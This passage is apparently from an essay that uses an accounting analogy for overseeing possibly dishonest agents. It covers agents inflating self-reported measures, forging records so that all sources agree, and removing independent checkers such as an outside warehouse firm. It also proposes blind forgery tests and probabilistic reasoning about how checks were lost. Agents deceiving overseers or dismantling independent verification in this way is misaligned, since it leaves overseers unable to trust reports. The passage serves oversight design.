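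The accountant should calculate these measures herself, since agents could make them look better than they are. She should also be suspicious if unexplained differences between records disappear while she is losing outside sources. The records may agree only because the agents now write all of them.

The board can also test its checks directly. It could take 20 past reports that it knows to be true and toss a coin for each one. If the coin lands heads, an outsider alters the report and forges documents to match. Checkers who haven't seen the reports before then use their normal methods to decide which are false. If they are right about only 10 of the 20, they are doing no better than guessing, which would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. But success would show only that they can catch this forger, and the company's agents may be better at forging.

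An unverifiable report may still be true, because a useless check is not evidence for or against it. But the way the board lost its checks may be evidence. Suppose honest agents would replace the outside warehouse company 10% of the time to save money, and dishonest agents would do so 30% of the time. If the agents replace it, then even if nobody has found any pallets missing, the odds that the agents are honest fall from, say, 9:1 to 3:1.
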